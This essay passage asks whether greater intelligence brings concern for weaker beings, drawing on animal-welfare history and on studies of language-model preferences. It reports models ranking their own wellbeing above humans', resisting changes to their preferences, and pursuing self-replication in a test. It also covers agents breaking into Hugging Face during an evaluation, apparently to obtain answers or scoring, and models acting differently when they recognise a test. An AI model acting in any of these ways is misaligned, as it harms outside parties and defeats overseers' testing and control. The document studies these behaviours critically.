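Education made practically no difference to how much people cared about animals. Open-minded thinking, which means being willing to consider new possibilities and change one's beliefs, was weakly linked to caring about animals and could account for 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Empathic concern, which is close to affective empathy, could account for about 21 per cent. Among people with similar views about hierarchy, the link with open-minded thinking disappeared, but much of the link with empathic concern remained.

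Nobody in this study took an intelligence test, and years of schooling are a crude substitute. People also described themselves in all the questionnaires, so those who like to seem kind may have scored high on both empathy and concern for animals. Even so, the pattern counts somewhat against the idea that thinking alone produces concern for simpler beings.

*Becoming speciesist* reports two experiments that compared children with adults in the United States and Spain. Participants had to choose between humans and monkeys with different levels of cognitive ability in a set of dilemmas. Children were less likely than adults to put the humans first. Adults reason better than children and know far more about monkeys, but they have also had longer to absorb the customs of a society that eats animals and experiments on them.

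The participants also tended to favour the individual with greater cognitive ability, whatever its species, although children did so less reliably. A superintelligence that learned this habit from people might treat ants much as people do, but it might also rank people well below itself and other machines.

### What humanity has done with its knowledge

Individual people differ too little in intelligence to show what a vast gain in ability would do. Humanity as a whole offers another comparison, because people today probably have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago but together understand and control far more.

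People have come to treat some animals better. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. Most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, and several whale populations have since recovered. In 2022 Britain extended the legal recognition of animal feelings to crabs and octopuses, partly because of evidence from biologists that they can suffer. Here, understanding led to concern, even for animals that few people find lovable.

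Farming has grown at the same time. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year. That is nearly nine land animals and more than twelve fish for each of the world's roughly eight billion people. Most of the land animals are chickens. Breeders and nutritionists now understand how chickens grow in enough detail to raise one to slaughter weight in about six weeks, but this knowledge has largely served people who wanted cheaper meat.

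People have known for decades that pigs are intelligent, and they still farm them. An optimist might answer that people eat animals because they need food and the alternatives are still expensive or unappealing. If good substitutes became cheap enough, people might close most livestock farms, and later generations might wonder how anyone had tolerated them. Even then, people would have spared the animals partly because substitutes had become cheap, decades after learning that pigs are intelligent.

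Growing concern for animals and growing harm to them can also have a common cause, such as wealth. A richer society can afford national parks and animal sanctuaries, but also chicken every day. So we can't tell from history what effect knowledge has by itself. History does show that a species can get much better at understanding simpler beings and protect some of them for their own sake, while killing more of the others than ever before.

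### What language models prefer

Developers make AI systems of very different ability in much the same way, which allows a comparison that isn't possible with people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues studied the preferences of 23 language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025), from very small models to the leading ones of the time. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred.

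They then looked for a set of scores that would predict the answers. In their method, each outcome x has an average value μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub>², which allows for inconsistent answers. To predict how often a model will pick x over y, they first work out

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The chance that the model picks x is then the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. If x has an average value of 1, y has an average value of 0, and each has a variance of one half, then z is 1 and the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

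The scores fitted larger models better. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, like those of the person who kept paying to swap one fruit for another. The largest had them in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, whereas a model that answered at random would have them in a quarter. Taylor predicted that intelligence would make preferences more consistent, and here it seems to have done so, at least if a model's answers to such questions count as preferences.

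More capable models also had more similar preferences. The models had learned from overlapping collections of text, which Mazeika and colleagues think probably explains the similarity. If so, the similarity is weak evidence that intelligent minds converge on the same values, and it doesn't show that the shared values are right.

The shared preferences were not especially benevolent either. The researchers compared how much models valued different numbers of lives, or amounts of wellbeing, for various groups. GPT-4o, a widely used model that OpenAI released in 2024, preferred saving one life in Japan to saving roughly ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of certain people. It might well have denied having such preferences if asked directly.

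These exchange rates look more precise than they are. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that a model's score for saving N lives rises with the logarithm of N, so going from one life to ten adds as much as going from a million to ten million. A fairly small difference in how a model ranks two groups can then become a ratio of ten to one. The models also had to reply with only "A" or "B", which is an odd situation, and they might behave quite differently when running a hospital's waiting list.

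Some of the trends were reassuring. Larger models tended to be more opposed to an AI gaining power by force, though a few capable models were exceptions. Models of all sizes moderately favoured other kinds of power. But larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had changed. The cube-maker would object to such a change for the sake of its cubes, but a language model might object because it has read many stories in which people resist brainwashing. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this result doesn't show that models resist retraining.

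The researchers also tested whether models value some things only as a means to others. They wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two possible starting points and two possible endings. In one, working hard might make a promotion more likely. The larger the model, the better its values for the starting points matched its values for the endings they usually led to. When the researchers changed the probabilities so that working hard made a promotion less likely, the match was much worse. Larger models therefore seem to know what is useful for what and to rank outcomes accordingly. This supports something like Thorstad's usefulness claim, but falls well short of establishing his disempowerment claim.

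*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked for instrumental goals in how language models carry out tasks. The researchers suspected that training a model directly to achieve results would encourage such goals more than training it on human approval. In one early case, a model given the task of making money pursued self-replication as a step towards it. Cases like this show that instrumental goals can appear in a system that isn't alive and has never had to compete for food, but not how often a model would act on them outside a test.

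### How language models treat animals

A language model is in some ways a good test of the reassuring argument. It was trained on more writing about pigs than any farmer has read, and it has no appetite for pork. If knowledge without appetite were enough for concern, language models should show strong concern for pigs.

Jotautaitė and colleagues tested 17 models on 1,003 remarks by imaginary people about using animals, mostly for food, clothing or sport. In one, a person says they love their pigskin jacket because it is soft and durable. On average, the models classified 86 per cent of the remarks as speciesist but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. The models therefore often recognised an attitude that disadvantages animals without judging it wrong.

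More capable models weren't consistently more critical. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet marked 30, 19 and 21 per cent of the remarks as wrong. Google's Gemini models became about 6 percentage points less critical with each version. DeepSeek's reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, was 8 points more critical than the company's ordinary chat model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may follow a different pattern.

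The answers follow familiar customs. Models objected to 49 per cent of the remarks about fur but only 28 per cent of those about meat, and they were more protective of rabbits than of sheep. When asked to write at greater length, models often made excuses for harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. Sheep probably don't suffer less than rabbits, so the difference more likely comes from how people write about them.

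Many thoughtful people see nothing wrong with a leather jacket, so a model that calls the jacket acceptable hasn't necessarily made a moral mistake. But Singer, Pearce and others who expect reason to widen moral concern would presumably expect better reasoners to object more, and the better reasoners in this test didn't.

The researchers also gave seven models questionnaires and dilemmas designed for people. The models expressed slightly less speciesism than people, but when they had to choose, they more often saved one human over several animals. When a human and an animal had equal mental abilities, the models showed no preference for the human. When the animal was more capable, they tended to save the animal. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may value cognitive ability more than species. A superintelligence with the same values would have a reason to favor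 people over ants, but little reason to favor people over other superintelligences.

### Agents that overstep their limits

Since those studies, developers have used language models as agents, which carry out long tasks and can affect the outside world. Agents' behavior is better evidence than models' answers to questionnaires, and some of it has been alarming.

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent might do something like this to steal the answers to the evaluation or to find out how the evaluation calculates scores.

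Wanting to know about the scoring would be a kind of curiosity, most like the mining machine's interest in the ant nest. The agent would want information relevant to its task, and the company would be in the way. It could harm the company without hating it or wanting power. It could also understand why the harm was wrong, since language models can usually explain why breaking into someone else's computers is wrong.

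A developer might also hold back a new model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. That would show that more recent training hadn't been enough to make the model dependable, but it wouldn't prove that the model behaved worse than earlier ones would have in the same tests.

Developers have also reported progress. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the company called it its most robustly aligned model yet, meaning roughly that it behaved most reliably as its developers intended. A company has an interest in saying this about a new product, though it also has the best access to the test results. Such a claim can be true even if agents keep causing serious incidents, because a model can misbehave less often than its predecessors and still do something much worse when it does.

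Counting incidents is a poor way to find out whether more intelligent systems are less kind. An older model might have been just as willing to break into Hugging Face but unable to do it. Similarly, an enraged toddler does less damage than a mildly annoyed adult because the toddler is weaker.

### Training and tests

Good conduct in a language model may have little to do with its intelligence. Developers train models on human writing, which contains a great deal of moral advice, and then reward them for being helpful and avoiding harm. They may also give their most capable models more of this training, which could explain it if those models behave better. Training may explain bad conduct too. An agent that breaks rules to get a higher score may do so because its training rewarded high scores, not because intelligence makes minds ruthless.

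Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which could make the results misleading. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test. Suppose an older model recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 4 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will see it misbehave 2 per cent of the time. Suppose a newer model recognises 90 per cent of tests and also behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will see it misbehave only 1 per cent of the time, half as often as the older model, although it misbehaves two and a half times as often in real use.

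The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also in an evaluation. The company and the break-in were real, but some of the agents may have treated what they did as part of an exercise. If so, the incident is weaker evidence of how they would treat a company they believed to be real.

A better experiment would train models of many sizes on the same text, with no further training in good behaviour, and test whether the larger ones treated weaker beings better. Another would try to change one model's values without changing its abilities. Mazeika and colleagues tried something like this with a small version of Meta's Llama model. They used a larger model to play a panel of American citizens with varied backgrounds, recorded which outcomes the panel preferred, and trained the small model to give the same answers. They also designed the training to preserve the small model's general command of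 language.

The small model agreed with the panel's majority on 73.2 per cent of the test questions before the training and 90.6 per cent afterwards. The researchers chose the panel because they wanted the model's values to be fair. The same training could presumably have taught the model the preferences of a panel that didn't care about animals.
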